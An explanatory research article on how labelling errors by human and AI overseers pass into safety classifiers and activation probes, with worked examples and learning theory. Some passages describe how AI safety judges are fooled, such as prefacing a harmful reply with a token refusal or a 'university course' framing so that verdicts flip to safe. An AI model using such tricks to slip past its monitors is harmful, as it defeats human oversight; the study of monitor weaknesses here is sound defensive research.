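# Whether self-supervised features protect safety classifiers from overseers' labelling errors

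## How safety classifiers are trained, and two ways their labels can be wrong

A safety classifier is a model that marks the inputs or outputs of an AI system as harmful or acceptable. Companies that run chatbots use these classifiers alongside the main model. One classifier may score each request before the main model answers, and another may score the answer as the main model writes it. A score above a set threshold stops the exchange or sends it to a slower, more thorough check.

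A classifier learns what counts as harmful from examples labelled by an overseer, which can be a person or an AI model. Overseers make mistakes, and a classifier can repeat them on new examples that no overseer has seen. A mistake repeated this way is an inherited error. Many current classifiers are small additions to a large network trained mainly on raw text, without labels for harm. There is some reason to hope this protects against inherited errors, because the overseer had no part in forming the network's internal representations and can influence only the small addition. It is less clear how much protection this gives, especially when the overseer's mistakes follow a pattern.

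Developers already rely on this design. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a small classifier screens all traffic by reading the internal activity of the company's language model Claude, and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the small classifier passed on about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system refused 0.05%. Google has put comparable classifiers for cyberattack requests into Gemini, drawing on *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). In a two-stage system, the larger classifier never receives a message that the small one scores as harmless, so it cannot correct a miss that the small one learned from wrong labels.

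### Where the labels come from

Some labels come from people. For the test set of *WildGuard* (2024), an open moderation tool, three annotators independently judged each pair of prompt and response. The developers used the majority verdict as the label and dropped items on which no two annotators agreed. They then ran GPT-4 over the set and inspected by hand the items where its labels differed from the annotators'. Agreement between annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.72 for whether the response was a refusal, but only 0.55 for whether the prompt was harmful and 0.50 for whether the response was harmful. For technical subjects, developers use specialists. Cybersecurity experts labelled Kramár and colleagues' short attack prompts, as well as harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as one to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

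Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and AI judges now produce many labels instead. *DT-Guard* (2026) collected 1.9 million samples from safety datasets with conflicting labelling rules and used a language model, GLM-5.1, to annotate them under one scheme: the user's intent, then the category of risk, then the verdict. It compared the new verdicts with the original labels, with rounds of voting and expert checks, and kept about 450,000 prompts and 361,000 responses. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen Team had several of its models vote on unlabelled examples. The votes reached an F1 score above 0.9 against human labels (F1 penalises both misses and false alarms). This is good agreement, but a bias that the models share with the human annotators would not lower the score. The team acknowledged that annotation errors remained, and had models trained on one half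 of the data relabel the other.

With synthetic data, the label exists before the text. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and restricted categories, such as "explaining high-school chemistry" and "purifying restricted chemicals". A language model that had not been trained to refuse then wrote queries and answers for each category, and the category supplied the label. An error arises when the text does not match the instruction used to generate it. Anthropic filtered out one obvious case, in which the model had refused to write what the prompt asked for. *BARRED* (2026), which presents a method for training a classifier from a written policy and a few unlabelled examples, notes that labels generated by language models often contain enough errors to degrade the classifier.

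Real systems mix these sources. Kramár and colleagues combined expert labels with synthetic conversations and ordinary user traffic, which they treated as benign. They suspected that labelling errors explained some of their weaker test results but did not count the errors. One classifier can also label another's training data. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that a probe's overall performance was similar whether it was trained on the synthetic pipeline's yes-or-no labels or on graded scores from a larger classifier. The comparison does not show whether the two versions of the probe made the same mistakes.

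### Self-supervised features and probes

A neural network turns its input into vectors, long lists of numbers called activations, one layer after another. Self-supervised features are activations that a network learned to produce by predicting or comparing raw data, without labels for any task. A common method for images trains the network to give similar vectors to two differently cropped and recoloured copies of a photograph, and dissimilar vectors to different photographs. Another hides patches of the picture and trains the network to fill them in. A language model learns by predicting the next word. No labels mark which texts are dangerous, but topic, tone and purpose all help to predict how a text continues, so the activations come to carry information about them.

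A developer who wants a classifier can leave the network unchanged and train only a small model on its activations. The activations are then frozen features, and the small model, often a linear one, is a probe. For a message x, let φ(x) be the vector of features, for instance the average of one layer's activations over all the words. A linear probe computes

p(x) = σ(w·φ(x) + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

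where p(x) is the estimated probability of harm, w holds one weight per feature and b is an offset. Training chooses w and b to minimise the logistic loss, also known as binary cross-entropy, over the labelled examples:

L(w, b) = −Σᵢ [ỹᵢ log p(xᵢ) + (1 − ỹᵢ) log(1 − p(xᵢ))]

Here ỹᵢ is 1 if the overseer called example i harmful and 0 otherwise. The true label yᵢ does not appear in the formula. Developers usually add a penalty on large weights. If the probe gives a truly harmful message a 0.9 probability of being harmful, the loss on that example is 0.11 with a correct label and 2.30 with a wrong one. In gradient descent, each example moves w in proportion to (ỹ − p(x))φ(x), so a wrong label has the largest effect where the probe was confidently right. The loss therefore offers no protection against wrong labels. Any protection has to come from the features and from the limits on what a weighted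 sum of them can express.

In 2025, for example, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic built probes to detect attempts to extract information about biological weapons (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). They took about 70,000 prompts, half of them such attempts and half harmless, all written by Claude 3.5 models from a constitution and then disguised by translation, ciphers and known jailbreak templates. They ran the prompts through a model of the Claude 3 Sonnet family, rescaled the activations to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights. Averaging over a long prompt can hide a short dangerous passage, so one version scored every token (a word or part of a word), kept a running average that gave half its weight to the newest score, and used the highest value that average reached. This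 probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model, with almost no extra computation. The harmful test prompts included about 2,500 from people attacking an earlier system, but nobody had yet attacked the probes directly.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, took more care with their labels. Their probes read layer 31 of the 80 layers of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and flagged conversations in which an answer could have serious consequences. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. Its first attempts relied too heavily on particular words, so the researchers changed the procedure and removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label from words such as "minor" or "trivial". They also removed examples that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence. The best probes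 performed as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors. But GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so a probe that had copied one of its systematic mistakes would have been marked correct for repeating it. Hand labels on subsets of the data agreed closely with GPT-4o's, which makes a large effect unlikely, although the researchers had also removed ambiguous items from the test sets.

A chat model's features are not purely self-supervised. Developers train chat models further on human judgements of their answers, including judgements about harm, so the activations may carry traces of earlier overseers' judgements. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes to four base models, which had not gone through the usual chat training, and to the chat models built from them. Tsatsos tested them on prompts from XSTest,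 whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). The AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores above a random safe one, was 0.88 to 0.93 for the base models and 0.90 to 0.95 for the chat models. In these model families, at least, most of the separation was present before the chat training.

### Random, class-dependent and systematic errors

A label error is random if its chance does not depend on the content of the example. A tired rater who sometimes hits the wrong key makes errors of this kind. The chance of a class-dependent error depends only on the example's true class. For example, an overseer might miss 40% of harmful messages and wrongly flag 5% of benign ones, with no pattern inside either group. A confusion matrix, a table of how often the overseer gives each label for each true class, describes such an overseer completely. In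 the notation of the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), its entries are Tᵢⱼ = p(ỹ = j | y = i), where y is the true class and ỹ is the label given.

A systematic label error is more likely for some recognisable kinds of example than for others, even within one class. Such errors are a form of instance-dependent noise, and *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) writes the label's distribution under this noise as P(ỹ | x, y). The term also covers errors caused by difficulty alone. For example, *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) notes that doctors mislabel blurry X-rays more often than sharp ones. Blur need not favour either diagnosis. By contrast, an overseer who treats swearing as a sign of danger errs in a predictable direction, which a classifier can learn.

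Systematic errors also recur on the same examples. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) describes an experiment that corrupted the same dataset ten times. Class-dependent errors affected different examples each time, whereas errors generated with a language model kept affecting the same ones. When errors recur like this, a second opinion from the same kind of overseer is much less useful.

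### Errors and disagreements

All these definitions assume a true label, which is not always available for harm. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) separates annotation errors, which have invalid causes such as carelessness or misread instructions, from human label variation, which reflects real ambiguity or differing values. It cites a study of two datasets in which people chose between answers. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure error. Choosing the better answer is a different task from judging harm, but safety raters disagree a lot too. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an agreement coefficient of only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement, for DICES, a dataset of 350 conversations that 123 people each rated for safety.

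In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons behind such disagreement in the DICES ratings. The instructions asked only about the chatbot's reply. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the reply was fine, and those labels are wrong. Other raters marked a reply unsafe because the chatbot had changed the subject instead of objecting. The expert label was "safe", but the policy did not settle whether changing the subject was good enough, so their view had some justification. Age groups also differed over how a chatbot should handle a false claim, which looks more like a difference in values. Oesterling and colleagues concede that the line between an unclear policy and a clash of values is often blurred. The Qwen Team dealt with such cases by adding a third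 label, "controversial", for content on which reasonable policies differ.

A developer needs different remedies for a rater who consistently applies a stricter policy than the developer's and a rater who consistently misreads the instructions. But the probe receives only the labels, and the two raters look the same in the data. Errors that the probe inherits from its labels are easier to reason about in a case where we assume what the correct labels are.

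### Two overseers with the same accuracy

Suppose that half of all messages are harmful and half are benign. Independently of that, half are crudely worded and half are polite. Overseer A gives the wrong label to a random 30% of messages. Overseer B is swayed by wording. When the wording fits the verdict (crude and harmful, or polite and benign), B is right 95% of the time. When it does not, B is right 45% of the time. B's accuracy is the average of 95% and 45%, which is 70%, the same as A's. In 4,000 messages, the expected numbers of wrong labels are:

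| Kind of message (1,000 of each) | Wrong labels from A | Wrong labels from B |
|---|---|---|
| Crude and harmful | 300 | 50 |
| Polite and benign | 300 | 50 |
| Polite and harmful | 300 | 550 |
| Crude and benign | 300 | 550 |
| All messages | 1,200 | 1,200 |

Overseers A and B have identical confusion matrices, so the usual summaries cannot be used to distinguish them. Each labels 1,400 of the 2,000 harmful messages as harmful and wrongly flags 600 of the 2,000 benign ones. But eleven in twelve of B's mistakes fall on messages whose wording clashes with their content. This affects how much voting helps, even if overseers' mistakes on any given message are independent. The majority of three overseers like A is right on 78% of messages. With three like B, the figure is only 71%, because voting raises their accuracy to 99% where wording fits content but lowers it to 43% where it does not.

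B's numbers are invented, but wording could realistically mislead an overseer, and a later section covers the evidence that real overseers make such patterned errors. Wording can mislead probes too. Tsatsos tried the base-model probes on a second set of prompts that sounded harmful but that the set's makers had judged benign, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of them. Some of those flags may reflect mistakes in the second set's labels. Still, the probes' training labels came from XSTest, where alarming words occur in both classes, and not from an overseer like B.

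Suppose a network's frozen features carry information about both harmfulness and wording, as a language model's probably do. We train one probe on these features with A's labels and another with B's, where both sets of labels are 70% accurate. We then test both probes on new messages with known true labels. The aim is to find out how many of its overseer's mistakes each probe repeats, and whether it helps that the network learned its features without either overseer's labels.

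## The patterns in overseers' mistakes on safety data

Overseer B's habit of judging by wording was an assumption, but researchers have looked for such habits in real overseers in two ways. Some relabel existing data more carefully and see which labels change. This finds errors that occur in the data, but only if the new labels are more accurate than the old ones. Others change something superficial about a text, such as its tone, and see whether the overseer's verdict changes. They know the correct verdict stays the same, but they can't tell from the experiment how common such texts are in practice.

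### Relabelled safety datasets

In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) collected publicly available safety datasets to train a commercial classifier. When they read samples, they found that many labels were based on keywords and ignored context. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro relabel 48,218 texts and checked samples of its changes by hand. The model changed 20.9% of the labels, moving 9,738 texts from violation to acceptable and only 341 the other way. Annotators who react to alarming words would produce this pattern, but so would a relabelling model that is too lenient. Some changes may also reflect different rules, because Avinash and colleagues had mapped the datasets' categories onto four of their own, and a text that broke an original rule might not break the new one.

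*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, supports the same conclusion. It covers 1,420 apparent failures of the company's open prompt classifier on English safety benchmarks. Reviewers compared each case with the company's written policy and judged that the benchmark label was wrong in 731 cases (51.5%) and the classifier in 648. They left 41 open as ambiguous. The benchmark label was wrong in 77% of the apparent misses, where benign prompts such as "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination" had been labelled "harmful", but in only 3% of the apparent false alarms. Correcting the labels cut the smaller model's measured miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

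The reviewers looked only at cases where the classifier and the label disagreed, so 51.5% is not the benchmarks' overall error rate. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and that a classifier is right on 40 of those 50 examples and wrong on 40 of the other 950. Half of its 80 apparent failures are then labelling errors, although only 5% of all labels are wrong. Image benchmarks show how large this selection effect can be. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated error rates between 0.15% and 10.12% for common test sets. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) put the share of wrong labels at 36% or more for ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that earlier models had failed on.

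In the same example, the classifier repeated the annotators' mistakes on the remaining 10 wrong labels. Those cases look like successes, so reviewers who examine only failures cannot find the errors the classifier inherited.

Some of the 731 cases may also reflect differences in policy. Astroware's reviewers applied the company's rules, and one of the benchmarks was ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. *CourtGuard* (2026) examined cases in which a classifier's verdict differed from ToxicChat's label and attributed them mainly to mismatched aims and messy data, not to isolated slips by annotators. For example, ToxicChat marks an attempted jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training) even if the chatbot refused, but the same exchange would be acceptable under a policy about harmful replies.

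Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, found many errors in the opposite direction. They started from WildGuardMix, the dataset behind the WildGuard moderation tool, and selected prompts to which a set of trained classifiers gave a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Human annotators wrote what they thought the user wanted and then judged whether the prompt was harmful. Of the final 1,275 prompts, 72.5% kept their original label, 15.2% changed from safe to harmful, and 12.3% changed from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among adversarial prompts, in which a user hides the request behind a story or a role (18.7%, compared with 7.0% of other prompts).

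Ferrao and colleagues deliberately chose hard prompts, so 27.5% is not WildGuardMix's overall error rate either. Their annotators also agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of 0.55), so some of the changes probably replaced one defensible reading with another. Still, a model trained on the new labels did slightly better on held-out data than one trained on the old labels for the same prompts (an F1 score of 0.811 compared with 0.800), which suggests that the new labels were better on average.

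The two reviews found mistakes in opposite directions, but both kinds could come from judging a message by its wording. Astroware's published examples are mostly harmless requests that sound hostile, and many of the prompts that Ferrao and colleagues' annotators relabelled as harmful had an innocent cover story. Overseer B makes both mistakes, mislabelling crude benign messages and polite harmful ones. However, neither review counted how many errors were due to wording, so they do not show that real overseers are as biased as B.

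A dataset can also supply wrong labels even when its annotators follow their instructions. In the harmlessness part of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, annotators saw two replies to a provocative request and picked the more harmful one. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the replies judged less harmful. Only 11.8% were what a developer would want, such as a refusal with a reason. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed to give a useful answer, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative. A developer who labelled all the less harmful replies as harmless would therefore mislabel more than four in ten of them. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" also appear more often in the harmlessness part than in the helpfulness part, and Chehbouni and colleagues found that training on the dataset could make models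 refuse harmless questions about some groups more than others.

### Dialect and toxicity labels

Dialect is the longest-studied source of patterned errors. Sap et al. (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that markers of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in several widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on these datasets learned the correlation and were up to twice as likely to call tweets in the dialect offensive as other tweets. The annotators were at least partly responsible, since they called fewer of these tweets offensive when Sap et al. told them which dialect a tweet was probably in. According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the same bias in 2019 in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

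Later work examined which annotators make these errors. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in the dialect as racist, but the correlation was weak (0.089). Familiarity with the dialect may matter more. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) used reference labels from African American annotators fluent in the dialect for tweets that used it heavily. Other annotators' labels and the outputs of emotion-recognition models correlated more strongly with the dialect's swear words than the reference labels did. One popular model wrongly detected anger in 25% of tweets in general American English and in 60% of those in the dialect. These errors are the closest real counterpart to those of overseer B, a rater who mistakes rough wording for bad intent, although they concern anger rather than harm.

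AI annotators have the same tendency. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 language models from nine organisations on 20 pairs of messages. The messages in each pair had the same content, but one was in standard American English and the other in the dialect. On average, the models called the dialect version toxic 9 percentage points more often. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few pairs, but 18 of the 19 models leaned the same way, so a vote among several models would probably not remove the error.

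Moderation tools can err in different directions. *Not Safe for All* (2026) reports tests of image generators' safety filters on prompts in five non-standard dialects of English. One filter flagged too many harmless dialect prompts, while OpenAI's Moderation API missed too many toxic ones. A developer who knows that an overseer handles dialect badly still has to find out whether it flags too much or too little.

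### AI judges and the style of a reply

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges react to the tone of a chatbot's reply. They added a fixed piece of text before or after each of 300 harmful replies, leaving the reply itself unchanged. One addition was a token refusal ("I can't help with that") that then introduced the full harmful answer as a hypothetical. Another presented the answer as material for a university course. The table gives the percentage of correct "unsafe" verdicts that changed to "safe", next to how often the judge gave different verdicts on the same input.

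| Judge | Token refusal | University course | Self-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, told to ignore tone | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3 | 12.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

These errors are systematic. When Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts, GPT-4o-mini's rate fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Meta's moderation classifier, Llama Guard 4, gave the same wrong answer all three times on 11.9% of the replies with the course preface. The errors also depended on the topic. The token refusal changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 46% of the disinformation replies but on none of the 17 about malware. A refusal or a claim about a course arguably adds content as well as tone, and additions of pure tone, such as a disclaimer, changed only about 2% of verdicts from the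 two vulnerable judges.

An apology had a larger effect on older judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, showed 11 language models a reply next to a copy of itself that began with an apology, and asked which was safer. The right answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy almost every time, Command R tended to choose the one without the apology, and Command R Plus was nearly unaffected. In a more realistic test, where the two replies came from different models, adding an apology to one model's replies moved its win rate by at most 15 percentage points, and length moved it by less than 2.5. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current judges, and some newer judges in the table above resist such cues.

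Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found that judges identified overt harms such as violence more reliably than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Their consistency also varied with the language and style of the text, and different judges often disagreed about the same output. An overseer's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on a new category of harm.

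Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that judges that agreed more with human annotators were not necessarily more robust to superficial cues. In their example, if 80% of the safe replies in a test set contain an apology, a judge that only looks for apologies will often agree with the human labels.

### Testing on the overseer's own labels

The same difficulty arises when a developer tests a trained classifier on labelled examples held out from training. Memorising the training labels cannot help the classifier on these examples. But if the same overseer labelled both sets, as GPT-4o did for McKenzie and colleagues' probes, the test labels have the same systematic mistakes as the training labels.

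Overseer B makes the consequence easy to calculate. Take a probe that ignores content and flags every crude message. It is right about the crude harmful messages and the polite benign ones, and wrong about the other half. Compare it with a perfect probe, using the same four equally common kinds of message as before:

| Probe | True accuracy | Score on A's labels | Score on B's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
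| Always right | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Flags all crude messages | 50% | 50% | 75% |

The wording probe agrees with B on 95% of the messages where wording fits content and on 55% of the others, which averages 75%. The perfect probe agrees with B only when B is right. A developer who picks the probe with the better score on B's labels would therefore pick the wording probe, which is no better than a coin toss. Systematic errors like B's can reverse a ranking in this way, and more test data would not help, since it would only measure the 75% more precisely. A's random errors make the good probe's score too low but leave the ranking correct.

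This is one reason to take seriously the remark in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) that errors in evaluation labels do at least as much damage as errors in training labels. If Astroware's reviewers were right, the benchmarks had counted many of the classifier's correct answers as missed harm, and a developer who trusted the scores would have trained the classifier to flag jokes.

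A small sample of correct labels may not reveal that a probe relies on wording rather than content. Suppose wording fits content in 90% of real messages, so that B and the wording probe are both right 90% of the time. In a random sample of 100 correctly labelled messages, only about 10 would have wording that clashes with their content. The wording probe would get all of these wrong and still score about 90%, which many developers would accept. Törnberg similarly argues that comparing a model's labels with a few human ones is unlikely to reveal dialect bias, and the human labels may contain the same bias.

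A better check is to look at the clashing cases separately, or to write matched pairs in which only the suspected cue differs, as Törnberg and Zhou et al. did. Both methods miss any pattern that the developer doesn't already suspect.

### What scaling laws for safety probes measure

The most extensive measurements of safety probes so far come from Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They trained probes on 20 base models from five families, with between 32 and a million labels, to see whether a probe's performance is predictable from the size of the model and the number of labels. Their measure of error, E, is 1 minus the AUC, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfect. With a million labels, the error falls as a power of model size:

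E(N) = A·N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, and A and α are constants fitted for each task, model family and type of probe. For a task of telling true statements from false ones, with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and the all-layer probe from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22. Each doubling of model size therefore cut the error by about 14%. With fewer labels, the error lies between chance and this floor:

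E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · K/(K + D√N)

D is the number of labels and K is another fitted constant, here 3,400. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 10,000 labels, the formula gives an error of about 0.14, against a floor of about 0.10. Larger models need fewer labels to approach their floor. The smallest Qwen2.5 model needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its floor, and the largest needed 240. Wu and Wei fitted the laws to the smaller models in a family and predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

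A falling error means different things across the six datasets because their labels come from different sources. For the true-or-false task, Wu and Wei took facts from the database Wikidata and made false versions by swapping in another subject's answer. No overseer judged the statements, so apart from mistakes in the database, a lower error means that the probe is better at telling facts from falsehoods. The dataset on sycophancy, in which an assistant agrees with a user's claim, reuses these facts. The labels in the policy-violation dataset come from human votes, categories listed by earlier datasets and, for some rows, a jury of language models. The size law fitted this dataset least well, and Wu and Wei suspect this is because its labels are noisier.

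The labels in the other three datasets depend on Claude's judgement. Claude rewrote harmful requests from public collections and wrote a harmless version of each, keeping as many of the same words as possible. The label records which version Claude wrote as the harmful one. The jailbreak and prompt-injection datasets place these pairs inside other texts and keep the labels. A lower error on these tasks therefore means that the probe is better at predicting Claude's labels, which are a good stand-in for harm only where Claude was right.

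Wu and Wei tried to keep individual words from revealing which texts were harmful. On 14 public safety datasets, a classifier that only counted words had reached an AUC between 0.70 and 1.00, so a high score on them doesn't necessarily require recognising harm. While Claude wrote the new pairs, a program tracked words that kept appearing on one side and had Claude use them on the other side in later pairs. Some imbalance remained after corrections. Out of roughly 520,000 pairs, those with "never" only in the harmful twin still outnumbered those with it only in the harmless twin by 7,377.

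Matching the words does not correct a wrong label, though. A separate check flagged 5.26% of the pairs, mostly because the request labelled harmful seemed too mild or unclear, and Wu and Wei kept these pairs in the data. If every flag was correct and concerned the request labelled harmful, a perfect judge of harm could do no better than chance at ranking those requests above harmless ones, and its measured error would be about 0.026. A probe could get below that only by learning what Claude's mild requests have in common, which would improve its test score but make it repeat the labelling error in use.

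Developers can still use the laws to estimate how many labels a probe needs to reproduce a given labelling. But Wu and Wei did not vary how often the labels were wrong or in what pattern, so their curves don't show whether a million labels from an overseer like B would bring a probe closer to the truth or to B's labels.

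## What any learner can recover from mislabelled examples

With enough labels, plain training finds the correct classifier if the labels come from overseer A, but if they come from overseer B it finds a rule that flags crude messages and is right half the time. Both overseers label 70% of messages correctly, so the difference comes from which messages they mislabel. Learning theory describes fairly exactly which mistakes a learner can average away, and the results hold whether or not the features are self-supervised.

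### Random flips

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied the simplest case of mislabelling. A teacher labels examples by a correct rule that the learner doesn't know, but flips each label with probability ρ, regardless of the example's content. The learner has a list of candidate rules that includes the correct one, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. They give the example of a customs officer who learns to recognise smugglers from luggage searches that sometimes miss the contraband.

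Take a candidate rule that is wrong on a share d of examples. It disagrees with the given label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or when the rule is right and the label wrong. Its rate of disagreement is therefore

d(1 − ρ) + (1 − d)ρ = ρ + d(1 − 2ρ).

If ρ is below one half, this is lowest when d is 0, so the correct rule still fits the labels best. With A's 30% random error rate, the correct rule disagrees with 30% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong on one message in ten disagrees with 34%. A recent survey, *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026), says that plain training works under random errors because more accurate rules still fit the labels better.

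The differences between rules do shrink, and a learner needs more labels to detect them. To find a rule with error below τ among N candidates, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (τ²(1 − 2ρ)²)

labels. For a million candidate rules and τ and δ of 5%, that is about 14,000 labels without errors, 88,000 with 30% of them wrong, and 1.4 million with 45% wrong.

This still works when an adversary chooses some of the errors. Diochnos also covers a model in which a coin toss decides which labels an adversary may change, and the adversary chooses which of those to flip. Plain training needs no more labels than before, because the adversary can't concentrate the damage on one kind of message. But if the adversary can rewrite the examples as well as their labels, no learner can guarantee an error below τ once the adversary controls a share τ/(1 + τ) of the examples,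 which is 4.8% when τ is 5%.

### Errors that depend on the class or the content

For more general errors, let η(x) be the true probability that a message with features x is harmful, and η̃(x) the probability that the overseer labels it harmful. If the overseer misses harmful messages at rate ρ₊(x) and wrongly flags benign ones at rate ρ₋(x), then

η̃(x) = (1 − ρ₊(x))·η(x) + ρ₋(x)·(1 − η(x)).

The best possible classifier flags a message when η(x) is above one half. Plain training on many labels approaches a classifier that applies the same threshold to η̃(x). The table shows when the two classifiers agree. "Clear-cut" means η(x) is always 0 or 1.

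| Type of error | Flip rates | Is the best classifier unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| Random | One constant | Yes, if below ½ |
| Class-dependent | One constant per class | Yes, if both are below ½ and the truth is clear-cut |
| Input-dependent | Vary with content, equal for both classes | Yes, if below ½ everywhere |
| Input- and class-dependent | Vary with both | Yes, if below ½ everywhere and the truth is clear-cut |

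The class-dependent overseer from the first section missed 40% of harmful messages and wrongly flagged 5% of benign ones. Clearly harmful messages still get the right label 60% of the time, so a classifier trained on this overseer's labels learns to flag them. But the probability that the overseer labels a message harmful, η̃(x), is 0.05 + 0.55·η(x), which is above one half only if the true probability of harm, η(x), is above about 0.82. The classifier therefore passes messages with a true probability of harm between 0.5 and 0.82, which it should flag.

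If the overseer missed 60% of harmful messages, the classifier would never flag anything. The labels would still be informative, since harmful messages would be labelled "harmful" eight times as often as benign ones. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* assumes only this weaker property, that ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) is below 1 at every input. Under that assumption, a method that uses the labels differently, for example by correcting for known error rates, can work where plain training fails.

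When the error rate varies with content, an average rate below one half does not guarantee that a learner will find the correct rule. Angluin and Laird give an example with two kinds of item, a and b, both in the class to be learned. Item a makes up 10% of examples and is mislabelled 60% of the time, while b makes up the rest and is mislabelled 48% of the time. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, which is the average error rate, but the rule that accepts only b disagrees with 47.2%, so a learner with enough data picks the wrong rule.

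Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved that the problem disappears if the error rate is below one half for every input. They assume that the overseer's error rate ρ(x) can depend on the content in any way but is the same for both true classes. The formula above then becomes

η̃(x) − ½ = (1 − 2ρ(x))·(η(x) − ½).

The factor 1 − 2ρ(x) is positive, so η̃(x) and η(x) are on the same side of one half. Patterned errors move the overseer's probabilities closer to one half by an amount that varies with x.

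Menon and colleagues also tried a version of this on images of handwritten sixes and sevens. They flipped labels more often for digits near the boundary between the classes, but never more than half the time. An ordinary least-squares classifier correctly labelled 94% of new digits when 30% of the training labels were wrong, 83% when 39% were wrong and 69% when 45% were wrong. The theorem guarantees full recovery only with unlimited data, and with limited data accuracy can fall quickly as the error rate approaches one half.

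### Relative signal strength

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, introduced a measure of how much the labels reveal about the truth at each point. Relative signal strength compares how clearly the given labels favour the right answer with how clearly true labels would. For two classes it is

M(x) = max{ (η̃(x) − ½) / (η(x) − ½), 0 }.

M(x) is 0 where most of the labels are wrong, 1 where the labels are as clear as the truth, and above 1 where they are clearer. For example, if a message is harmful with probability 0.6 and the overseer calls it harmful 90% of the time, M(x) is 0.4/0.1, or 4.

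For more than two classes, we take the gap in probability between the most likely label and each other label, divide it by the same gap for the true probabilities, and keep the smallest ratio. Suppose a message certainly belongs to one of three categories, and the overseer chooses that category 60% of the time and the others 30% and 10%. Both true gaps are 1, so the relative signal strength is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

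For overseer A, a harmful message has η(x) = 1 and η̃(x) = 0.7, so the signal strength M(x) is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Benign messages give the same value. Overseer B is right 95% of the time on messages whose wording fits their content, which gives 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. When wording and content clash, B is right 45% of the time. The ratio is then −0.05/0.5 = −0.1, and because it is negative, the signal strength is 0.

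A third overseer, C, helps to separate the effect of a pattern in the errors from the effect of a wrong majority. C is right 85% of the time where wording fits content and 55% of the time where it clashes. C's average accuracy is also 70%, and three quarters of C's mistakes fall on the clashing messages. The signal strength is 0.7 where wording fits and 0.1 where it clashes.

The measure applies to each point separately, so it can distinguish overseers with identical averages. *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (2026) uses it as the main tool for modelling differences between training and test data, and contrasts it with older theories that summarise these differences in one global distance.

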